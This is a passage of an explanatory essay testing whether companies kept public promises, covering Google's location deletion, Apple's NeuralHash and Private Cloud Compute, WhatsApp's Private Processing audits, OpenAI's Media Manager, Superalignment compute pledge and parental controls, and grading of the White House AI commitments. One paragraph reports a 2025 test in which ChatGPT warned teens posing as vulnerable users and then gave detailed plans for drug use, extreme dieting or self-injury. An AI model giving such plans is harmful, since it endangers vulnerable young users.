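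In the largest test, in autumn 2023, Accountable Tech and local partners made eight trips to clinics in seven states. Google kept the route for four of the trips, although the clinic's name did not appear, according to Accountable Tech's *As Google Rolls Out New Privacy Commitments*.

| Published | Tester | Trips that tested the promise | Trips whose route Google kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Accountable Tech | 2 | 2 |
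| April 2023 | Accountable Tech | 1, with three phones | 1 |
| May 2023 | The Washington Post | Visits in two states | No consistent pattern |
| January 2024 | Accountable Tech | 8 | 4 |

### Google's answer and the meaning of "delete"

Three days after The Washington Post's article, Google added a note to its original announcement, without mentioning the tests or admitting a failure. Google explained that location estimates can be wrong inside buildings, underground or in dense areas, and that visits to general hospitals might stay on record. Entries that users had added or confirmed by hand could also remain, which Google said it would soon prevent.

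The first of these explanations might account for some of the routes that Google kept. Accountable Tech believed that Google had removed the clinic's name from the four routes in the 2023 test. If so, Google's systems had recognised the visits, and the condition in its promise did not justify keeping the routes. But the testers could see only that the name was missing. Google may never have placed the phone at the clinic. On one of the Los Angeles trips, its record had named a business next door instead. Google's logs could show which explanation is right.

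The result also depends on what Google meant by an "entry". Google may have kept its promise on all eight trips if it meant the named stop on the map, but it failed on four if it meant the record of the journey. Someone who fears prosecution would probably take the second reading, because a route that ends beside a clinic is nearly as revealing as the clinic's name.

### How little eight trips can show

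Accountable Tech compared its 50 per cent result to a coin flip and called it an improvement on its earlier research. Eight trips are too few to support either statement. With four cases in eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true retention rate runs from about 16 to 84 per cent. Even that range assumes a random sample, and the testers did not choose the places at random.

The improvement could easily be due to chance. The group made 11 trips with Location History on, and Google kept the routes of seven, including all three trips from before autumn 2023. If nothing had changed and the seven kept routes were a random selection from the 11 trips, they would include all three early trips 21 per cent of the time (7/11 × 6/10 × 5/9). The three phones in Washington add little evidence because they made the same journey.

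In January 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, described Google's record more strongly than the evidence allowed. Its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, *In re Google* (2024), cites Accountable Tech's 2022 investigation as showing that Google "routinely failed to delete" such location data. Only two trips in that investigation tested Google's promise to delete it. A few failures can show that Google's deletion was unreliable, but not that they were routine.

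### Why each check needed its own method

A planned visit costs little because the tester needs only a phone, a new account and a way to reach the clinic. The tester also knows exactly which settings were on and when the visit took place. Citizen Browser needed custom software, an outside security review and payments to thousands of people, but it captured suggestions based on people's real histories on Facebook. A test account with no history might have missed the problem, since The Markup reported no political recommendations for its 115 panelists who had not voted.

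A panel would have been a poor way to test Google, because researchers would have had to recruit people who had visited abortion clinics and ask for location records that those people might fear could be used against them. This would have created another copy for prosecutors to demand. It would have been safer to make more planned visits, with more phones and in more places.

Planned visits are also limited because testers can see only what Google displays in an account. They can confirm that Google has not deleted a record that still appears there, but Google may have a copy elsewhere of one that has disappeared. In 2022, Accountable Tech asked Google whether it would keep backups, a question that planned visits could not have answered.

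A panel's data collection depends on the code of the site it monitors. In September 2021 Facebook added junk text to the tags that screen readers use to describe a page to blind users. Citizen Browser's data collection fell, according to The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021). Edelson, then at New York University, ran a similar panel for political advertisements. The change disrupted that panel for about a week, until the team found a way around it. Facebook denied making any change to block research, but a month earlier it had disabled the accounts of researchers on Edelson's project, alleging that their data collection broke its terms of service.

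### Could anyone repeat these checks?

Citizen Browser stopped collecting data in 2021, according to *Citizen Browser*, an account by Waller, a member of the project. Someone could build another panel if enough people agreed to join and Facebook did not obstruct it, but finding recommendations for political groups would no longer show that Facebook had broken its word, because the promise no longer exists. In January 2025 Meta began reversing its limits on political recommendations. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around political content, Engadget reported in *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all*. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, lists "Groups You Should Join" among the places where such content may appear and does not mention the 2021 commitment.

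Google has also changed its promise. In December 2023 it announced that it would store Location History on users' devices and encrypt any backup they chose to keep in its cloud. Accountable Tech welcomed the plan as a significant step towards keeping the data from prosecutors, but doubted that Google would carry it out on time. Testers can still visit a clinic and see what their phone and account show afterwards, but they would need access to Google's servers or internal records to find out whether it has kept a readable copy. If the new design works as Google described, it protects people better than deleting the data after each visit, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

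## Apple's photo scanning and its Private Cloud Compute

Apple has twice published how a private system works so that outsiders could check it. In August 2021 it described software that would look for known child-abuse images among photos being uploaded from an iPhone to iCloud, its online storage service. In June 2024 it announced Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple promised that nobody, including its own staff, could read what users sent there. It cancelled the photo scanning before releasing it, but Private Cloud Compute is in use.

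### Matching photos against a list

*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes the scanning design, which relied on perceptual hashing. This technique turns a picture into a short code, or hash. A copy should keep the same hash even after someone resizes or compresses it. Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network to compute a 96-bit code. It tested whether two pictures were the same and did not judge what they showed, so it could find only copies of images that child-safety organisations already had on file.

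Each iPhone would have carried an encrypted list of those organisations' hashes in its operating system. When a user uploaded a photo to iCloud, the phone would have compared the photo's hash with the list and attached the result in a form that neither the phone nor Apple could read. Apple's servers could have decrypted the matches only after an account reached a threshold, initially 30. They would then have checked low-resolution copies of the matching photos with a second hash function, which Apple kept private. If that function also found a match, a reviewer at Apple would have looked at the copies before closing the account and reporting its owner.

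### The arithmetic behind one in a trillion

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year. It had compared 100 million photographs that were not abuse images with an American list of known abuse images, and found three false matches. For its calculation, it assumed a higher false-match rate of one in a million. Apple called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is about 33 times the measured one.

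Take a library of 100,000 photos. At one in a million, the expected number of false matches is 0.1. If a false match on one photo has no bearing on the others, the number of false matches follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly 30 is

C(100,000, 30) × (10⁻⁶)³⁰ × (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁹⁹⁹⁷⁰

The first factor is the number of ways to choose which 30 photos match, about 3.75 × 10¹¹⁷. The second is 10⁻¹⁸⁰ and the third is about 0.90. Their product is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶³, and including the chance of more than 30 matches raises it by less than half of one per cent. One in a trillion is 10⁻¹², so a threshold of eight would have been enough for this library. Apple chose 30 after assuming that every library was larger than the largest one in existence. With that threshold, its promise holds for libraries of more than five million photos.

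The result is so small because the calculation multiplies thirty one-in-a-million chances together. This is valid only if the errors are independent, and in a real photo library they may not be. Someone might take 30 nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, and a perceptual hash gives similar pictures the same or similar codes, so if one picture falsely matches, the others may too. If they all did, and the system counted each one, those pictures would give the account a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the threshold, which is a million times the limit Apple promised.

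Some kinds of photo may also produce more false matches than others. Open Privacy, a Canadian nonprofit, pointed out that outsiders knew nothing about the 100 million photos in Apple's test. An average over all of them could hide a much higher rate for people who mostly photograph one kind of subject. For a library of 100,000 photos, the rate makes this much difference:

| False-match rate for the owner's photos | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
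|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻³³ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | About 1 in 4 million |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20 | About 1 in 46 |

Two outside tests suggest that the kind of photo matters. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), a test by the computer-vision company's founder, compared the hashes of 1.43 million pictures from ImageNet, a collection used in AI research, with one another. Two pairs of plainly different pictures shared a hash: a nail with a ski, and a hatchet with a worm. The rate was about one in 500 billion pairs (Roboflow's figure is one in a trillion because it counted each pair twice). Roboflow thought this was plausibly consistent with Apple's result, depending on the length of the list, which it could not find.

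Faces gave a much worse result. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, found several pairs of different faces with the same hash after computing only about 65,000 hashes. With an ideal 96-bit code, they would have needed about 280 trillion. Since 65,000 photos form about 2.1 billion pairs, even one shared hash among them is more than 200 times Roboflow's rate. If the list had 200,000 entries and both the list and the library consisted of such faces, the false-match rate would be about 1 in 10,000 per photo, which is the third row of the table. On this rough estimate, Apple's "worst-case" rate is about 100 times too low for an album of portraits. The list length is invented, however, and outsiders cannot test photos against the real list. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their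 results.

Reaching the threshold by accident would probably not have led to a police report, because the private hash function and then a reviewer would still have checked the photos. A reviewer who saw ordinary portraits would not have reported anyone. The harm would have been that a stranger at Apple looked at someone's private photos.

### Forged matches and missed ones

Apple had said that researchers could inspect the code, and they did so before the launch. Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) notes that NeuralHash was already in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's software. On 18 August, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub published an implementation extracted from that version. Within hours, someone else had produced a collision, meaning two different pictures with the same hash.

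Apple told Vice that the extracted code was a generic version, not the final one. It also said the function was never meant to be secret, and that the private function on its servers would catch forged matches. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

The one-in-a-trillion figure covers only accidental matches. An attacker who can forge matches could try to send 30 of them to one person, but would first need the hashes of images on the encrypted list. The victim would then have to save the forgeries to iCloud, and the pictures would have to fool both Apple's second function and a human reviewer. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, thought that the most an attacker could do was "annoy Apple's response team", which seems about right given the published design.

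With the extracted code, people could also test how many copies NeuralHash would miss. Apple had said the function should tolerate cropping. Early tests quoted by Schneier on Security found that it tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also found that it often gave different hashes to pictures that look the same. The security blog Educated Guesswork discussed a smaller fault, which is that different iPhones compute slightly different hashes for the same photo, although the system needed exact matches. These errors affect how well the system would have worked, and Apple's review gave no rate for missed matches.

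### Who controls the list

The objection that did most to sink Apple's plan was that a government could have pressed the company to add other images, such as protest posters, to the list of images that phones would search for. A flawless hash function would not have answered that objection, because the phone would have looked for whatever was on the list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that the plan would open "a backdoor to increased surveillance and censorship".

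Apple had prepared several answers. The list would include only hashes submitted independently by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. Apple would publish a fingerprint of the whole list so users could check that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. An auditor could confirm that Apple had combined the organisations' submissions without adding or removing anything. Apple also said it would refuse any request to widen the list, and that its reviewers would reject matches that were not child-abuse images.

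These measures would have let outsiders check where the list came from and that it was the same everywhere. Outsiders still could not have checked what was on it, because almost nobody may legally possess the original images. Apple had only promised not to widen the list, and a law could have overridden that promise. A government that could force new images onto the list might also be able to force Apple to change its instructions to reviewers.

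Apple eventually adopted this objection itself. On 3 September 2021, less than a month after the extraction, it paused the plan so that it could "collect input and make improvements", according to a statement quoted in *Apple delays plan to scan iPhones for child exploitation images*. In December 2022 it cancelled the plan, saying that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data", as Gizmodo reported. Apple (2023) gave fuller reasons in August 2023, after the Heat Initiative asked it to honour the original promise. It said that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings, and asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political or religious material. In *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), TidBITS suspects that the company had been divided over the plan from the start.

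Apple focused on Communication Safety, which it had included in the same 2021 announcement. The feature warns children before they view or send nude pictures. Apple released it in December 2021 and later turned it on by default for all child accounts.

The cancelled plan still has consequences. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action that accused Apple of failing to limit the spread of abuse images on iCloud. The judge relied on Section 230, a law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. She wrote that no existing law requires companies to search for such images and that changing this is up to lawmakers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). A week earlier, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026) reported that West Virginia's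 separate case against Apple over such material will stay in state court. NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, and Apple has not disclosed what it does there, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel.

### How Private Cloud Compute identifies its software

Users of an ordinary cloud service have to take the company's word for what its servers do with their data. Publishing the code does not solve this, because a phone cannot verify that the server it connects to is running the published version. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a solution based on cryptographic attestation, in which a server's hardware signs a statement of which software the server has loaded.

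Apple computes a fingerprint of each software release and enters it in a public log, where anyone can detect an attempt to remove an entry. When a phone needs a server, it receives the server's encryption key and the fingerprint of the server's software, both authenticated by the server's hardware. The phone looks for the fingerprint in the log and encrypts its request so that only servers that pass this check can read it.

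Apple also promised to publish the software within 90 days of each log entry, or when the relevant updates came out, if that was sooner. Later in 2024, Apple published *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* and released the inspection tools it had promised in June. Anyone with a recent Mac can check the log, download a release and run a slightly modified version of the software on a simulated server, which Apple calls a Virtual Research Environment. Apple also published the source code of some security components. It offered rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious kind of attack and up to $100,000 for getting a server to run code that the attestation does not cover.

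If the hardware and the signing keys are sound, attestation establishes which code is running, but not that the code is harmless. A logged release could contain an unnoticed mistake or deliberate leak. Apple publishes most of the software only in compiled form, which is much harder to read than source code. A phone will also trust a logged release before outsiders can download it, so researchers might find a fault only after three months of use. The log still deters Apple from hiding something in a release, because the company must eventually publish what the phones accepted.

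Private Cloud Compute also has to decrypt each request to process it. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, called the design "exceptional" but explained that methods for computing on encrypted data cannot yet handle large language models. A flaw in the published code could therefore expose readable requests. Attestation also does not show whether the AI's answers are accurate or safe. Checking that would take separate tests of the model.

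Apple makes the chips that sign the attestations, so users also have to trust its hardware. Apple says an outside observer monitors the checks it makes before servers go into service. Since June 2026 the system has extended to data centres that Apple does not own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google's servers, with NVIDIA and Intel chips. For components that could leak user data, attestation on these servers depends on at least two independent vendors, and a public ledger lists the hardware. But Apple said this version would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, so early users did not have everything the announcement described. Apple promised to publish the software for these servers too, and to give researchers access to live ones, with details of the research programme to follow later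 in the year.

### Private Processing on WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta, its owner, cannot read them, which makes it hard to offer AI features that run on Meta's servers. In April 2025, before launch, Meta (2025) described a system called Private Processing that would let users send messages to an AI model, for example to summarise an unread group chat. Meta promised that nobody, including Meta, would be able to access the messages, and that independent researchers could "continuously verify" the system.

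Meta's design resembles Apple's but uses hardware from AMD and NVIDIA. Cloudflare keeps the public log, and Fastly relays requests so that Meta cannot see who sent them.

Meta hired two security firms and gave them its source code, which a real audit needs. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that NCC Group spent 115 person-days and found 21. heise online's *Writing Help* adds these up to 49, but the lists overlap. For example, both teams found that phones did not check the server's reported firmware version against AMD's certificate.

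One problem was that the server loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken its fingerprint of the software, so the fingerprint did not cover the file. A malicious Meta employee could have used the file to load extra code, such as a program that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the server's attestation. Attestations also carried no proof of when the hardware had made them, so someone who broke into a server once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them to impersonate it indefinitely.

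Meta fixed both faults before launch. It now restricts what the configuration file can contain and ties every attestation to a single connection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. According to the article, Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the audit lists two of the eight severe problems as only partly resolved. NCC Group counted 16 of its 21 findings as fixed.

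The reviews support Meta's privacy promise fairly well. Trail of Bits found no indication that Meta could read messages during processing or that the system kept them afterwards, and NCC Group read the code and reached the same conclusion. But Trail of Bits did not try physical attacks on the servers, and NCC Group warned that the code at launch might differ from the version it had read.

The promise that independent researchers could verify the system has less support. Meta planned to release the server software in compiled form, but outsiders could not rebuild it from public source code to confirm that the two matched. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay for publishing each release, as Apple had done. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that users must still trust Meta not to hide anything malicious in the closed parts of the code and to guard its signing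 keys. Users must also trust Meta not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly, which have contracts with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users. Meta has since put an AI writing assistant on the same system, according to heise online. In April 2026 Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had made progress towards software that outsiders could rebuild, but that fully achieving this remained difficult.

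## OpenAI's Media Manager and its computing pledge

Apple and Meta described their private systems in enough detail for outsiders to look for faults. OpenAI promised a tool, Media Manager, that would let creators keep their work out of AI training, and a share of its computing power for research on controlling future AI. It published no comparable detail about either promise, so nobody outside the company could follow its progress.

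### A tool for keeping work out of training

AI developers train their models on text, pictures and sound, much of it collected from the web. A website's owner can opt out of OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages. OpenAI conceded in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that this was an incomplete solution, because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears. A photographer might block the crawler on her own site while a magazine that bought her pictures allows it.

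In the same post, dated 7 May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager. Creators would use it to tell the company what they owned and "specify how they want their works to be included or excluded" from AI research and training. OpenAI aimed to have the tool "in place by 2025", which could mean before that year began or during it. Three weeks later, OpenAI staff told the US Copyright Office that they planned to launch it in "early 2025" and offer it worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024).

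OpenAI was designing Media Manager to recognise works by how they look or sound, because anyone can strip a label out of a file. For pictures, this resembles how Apple's NeuralHash matched images. But Media Manager also had to cover text, audio and video, and OpenAI wrote that building it would take "cutting-edge machine learning research". It had given itself about eight months to finish both the research and the tool.

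OpenAI had not released Media Manager by the start of 2025, so it missed its goal on the stricter reading of "by 2025". BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025) pointed out that the company released a new reasoning model and a video generator around a run of announcements in December 2024, but not Media Manager. One former employee told the news site TechCrunch that they did not believe the tool had been a priority, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025), though one person's impression is thin evidence of why it was late. Dataconomy reported that a lawyer who had worked on the tool became a part-time consultant in October 2024, and that OpenAI had made no public statement about the tool's progress.

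In July 2026 OpenAI's announcement was still online with the original goal and no update. Readers cannot tell from it whether the company has cancelled the tool, postponed it or is still working on it. OpenAI sometimes adds dated notes to old announcements, and added one to its page on parental controls that same month.

In the meantime, creators could block OpenAI's crawler or fill in a form asking the company to leave out particular works. Critics called both methods inadequate, according to DesignRush. It also quoted Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, who expected many creators to reject Media Manager anyway. On the day of the announcement, some had objected that an opt-out ignored the work OpenAI had already taken, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (2024).

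The delay matters for the same reason. OpenAI trains each new generation of its models from scratch on a new dataset, so a working tool could have kept a picture out of later models but not existing ones. Even if Media Manager had shipped, creators could have checked only whether it found copies of a picture they had registered. To confirm that OpenAI left those copies out of training, they would have needed access to its training data.

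### Twenty per cent of what?

Research on large AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and teams inside a company compete for them. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning an AI system smarter than all humans combined. *Introducing Superalignment* pledged 20 per cent of "the compute [computing power] we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

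Read literally, the pledge covers a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, for use by July 2027. The South China Morning Post instead described it as a share of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include future purchases. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described a team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute" and gave no cut-off date.

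A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20 per cent (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The pledge could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Suppose, for example, that a company has 10,000 chips when it makes the pledge. It runs 10,000 in the first year, 20,000 in the second, 40,000 in the third and 80,000 in the fourth. That gives it 150,000 chip-years (one chip running for one year) over the four years.

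| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the original chips each year | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| 2% of the original chips for three years, then 14% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the original chips each year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5.3% |
| 20% of all chips each year | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 30,000 | 20% |

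The largest total is 15 times the smallest. The second reading also delays any test of the promise, because a team with only 200 chips would count as on schedule for three years.

It is also unclear whether "secured" includes chips on order. If the company had 10,000 more on order in July 2023, counting them would double the first three totals. The researchers' share also depends on whether it is measured in chips or computing power. Suppose half of the original chips are newer models that each do three times the work of an old one. If the researchers get 2,000 old chips, they have 20 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power.

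### What the Superalignment team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI revised its compute budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

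The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, sat on the board and voted to fire him. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

Sutskever left in May 2024. Leike, who also resigned that month, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people ten months after announcing it. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm.

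Fortune's sources were anonymous and close to a team that had lost an internal contest for resources, so they may have been aggrieved. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, and some of the sources feared that talking would lose them their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. The sources were well placed to know what the team received, but probably knew less about what other teams spent on the same problem.

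Tech Brew reported that The New Yorker, in April 2026, put the team's share of computing at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Under the second reading in the table, such a small share in the first year would not break the promise, but any later increase would have come too late to help the team.

### How OpenAI later described the pledge

In a 2024 *Letter to OpenAI*, published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked what steps the company was taking to honour the pledge or, if it did not plan to, what percentage of its computing went to safety. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the pledge, which it said had always covered safety work across the company and not just one team, but it gave no percentage. NDTV reported that Altman wrote on 1 August of "at least 20% of the computing resources", without limiting this to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Taken literally,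 Altman's wording matches the last row of the table, and the letter's wording matches one of the first three.

The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's account, because the company wrote in it that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the compute was meant for solving the problem of controlling superintelligence, and OpenAI described its work on the safety of current products, such as ChatGPT, as additional to that. Counting all safety work made the 20 per cent pledge much easier to meet.

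A more recent use of computing power raises the same problem. In August 2026 OpenAI said a new system for monitoring its models used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the models it monitored, but did not say what share of its total computing that covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). This monitoring could count towards the pledge as OpenAI described it in 2024, but probably not under the 2023 wording. The pledge's four years end in July 2027. To check whether OpenAI kept it, an auditor would need the company's allocation records and a decision about which version of the pledge to apply.

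### Parental controls for ChatGPT

OpenAI has also made a safety promise and kept it on time. On 2 September 2025, it promised parental controls "within the next month" in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). By the middle of the month, it was promising them by the end of September, according to BGR's *New ChatGPT Safety Features Coming Soon*. It released them to all users on 29 September, 27 days after the first announcement (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025).

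| Promised on 2 September | Announced at launch on 29 September |
|---|---|
| Parents can link their account to a teenager's by email invitation | Available, if the teenager accepts |
| Age-appropriate rules for ChatGPT's answers, on by default | On automatically once the accounts are linked; only the parent can switch them off |
| Parents can disable features, including memory and chat history | Switches for memory, voice and image generation, but none listed for chat history |
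| Alerts when a teenager is in acute distress | Available, after trained staff review the case |

The chat-history control may have existed without appearing in the launch post, since NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) lists it among the controls introduced in 2025. OpenAI also added features it had not promised on 2 September, including quiet hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT.

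The "default" protected only teenagers who had linked their accounts to a parent's. They could unlink them, although OpenAI would notify the parent. Few teenagers may have had this protection, judging by the tiny enrolment reported for Snapchat's Family Center. To address this, OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages and apply teenage settings automatically, as it had set out on 16 September in *Building towards age prediction* (2025). When it launched the parental controls, it said this system was still months away.

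OpenAI later widened the alerts that parents receive, according to a note dated 13 July 2026 on *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), its Indonesian page for the parental controls. OpenAI would now tell parents, for instance, if it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity. By August 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) listed age prediction among the protections OpenAI had already rolled out.

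ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August 2026, and OpenAI expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. It automatically enrols anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's system judges to be under 18. The chatbot must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. It suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours. OpenAI promised alerts about eating disorders "in the coming weeks", so those alerts were still a pre-deployment claim on launch day.

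None of this establishes how well the protections work. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT usually warned them about risky behaviour but then gave detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The group ran the test before the parental controls existed, so it provides only a baseline for judging them. Researchers could put the same questions to an account with the teenage settings on and compare the answers. It would be harder to measure how often OpenAI mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, because they would need many users whose real ages they know.

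### Why the parental controls arrived on time

Any parent could open ChatGPT's settings at the end of September and see whether the parental controls were there, so a missed date would have embarrassed OpenAI within weeks. OpenAI was also under pressure from a wrongful-death lawsuit. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, alleged that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025). OpenAI also consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware before the launch.

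Visibility and pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because Media Manager would also have been visible, and OpenAI was already in copyright disputes when it announced the tool. The near date probably mattered more, though partly because it reflected how much work remained. OpenAI had started building family features earlier in 2025, and several of the controls only switched off existing ChatGPT functions. Media Manager still needed new research, and it would have deprived OpenAI of training data that the company believed it could lawfully use.

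The computing pledge had none of these advantages. Outsiders had no product to try, the deadline was four years away, and the senators asked about it only after the team had gone. OpenAI also could not use the chips it gave the researchers for anything else. If OpenAI had set a figure for each year, staff could have held the company to it by July 2024, and so could outsiders if OpenAI had published what it spent.

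## The White House and Munich pledges by AI companies

OpenAI made those promises on its own, but AI companies have also signed joint pledges. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their models from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-made sound and pictures, publish what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to new models from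 a company that stayed behind the leaders. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. The White House created no system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

### Thirty questions for 16 companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 signatories. They turned 30 phrases from the commitments into yes-or-no questions about whether a company had done what each phrase described. A company earned a point for each question if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence of a yes. The graders ignored leaks, press reports and outside tests.

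Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Companies earned points on about half of the indicators, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

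OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 per cent). The results section of the published paper gives an average of 53.3 per cent, but the abstracts of its various versions give 52, 53 or 54. The individual company scores in the paper average 52.5 per cent. If Adobe's score of 36.7 were a misprint for 50, they would average 53.3 and would also match the paper's averages for groups of companies.

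The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The published abstract gives an average score of 17 per cent for this commitment and the results section gives 22.9, but only 17 fits the paper's other figures. With three indicators and 16 companies, there were 48 possible points. The companies earned eight in total: OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, Amazon and Google must have earned one each, and the other eleven earned none.

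Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 for the other companies. Graders relied largely on this membership to award the point for joining a forum that shares information on risks, but that point adds only 3.3 percentage points, a small part of the gap. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that joined in September, at 69.0 per cent against 44.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices fitted the commitments better. Those companies may also just publish more, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations because they are based on publications.

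### Scoring one indicator

In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who try to prevent misuse of a product. The same sentence covers safety research, privacy and the protection of children, so the graders split it into four indicators.

For the first, the graders checked whether a company's documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed. Their documents described trust and safety assessments before a model's launch, and teams authorised to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, scored zero. Their teams may have had as much authority, but the graders found no published evidence of it.

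OpenAI did earn the next point, for advancing AI safety research. Fortune had reported by the end of 2024 that the company's Superalignment team never got close to the computing power it had been promised, but the graders' rules excluded press reports. Under those rules, a company also earned credit for a helpful step even if it was doing something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

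The graders rejected some of the companies' claims. Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to report flaws through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find them. It got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta argued that publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits counted as information sharing. The graders treated that as public reporting and required something more for information sharing.

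### Should silence count as failure?

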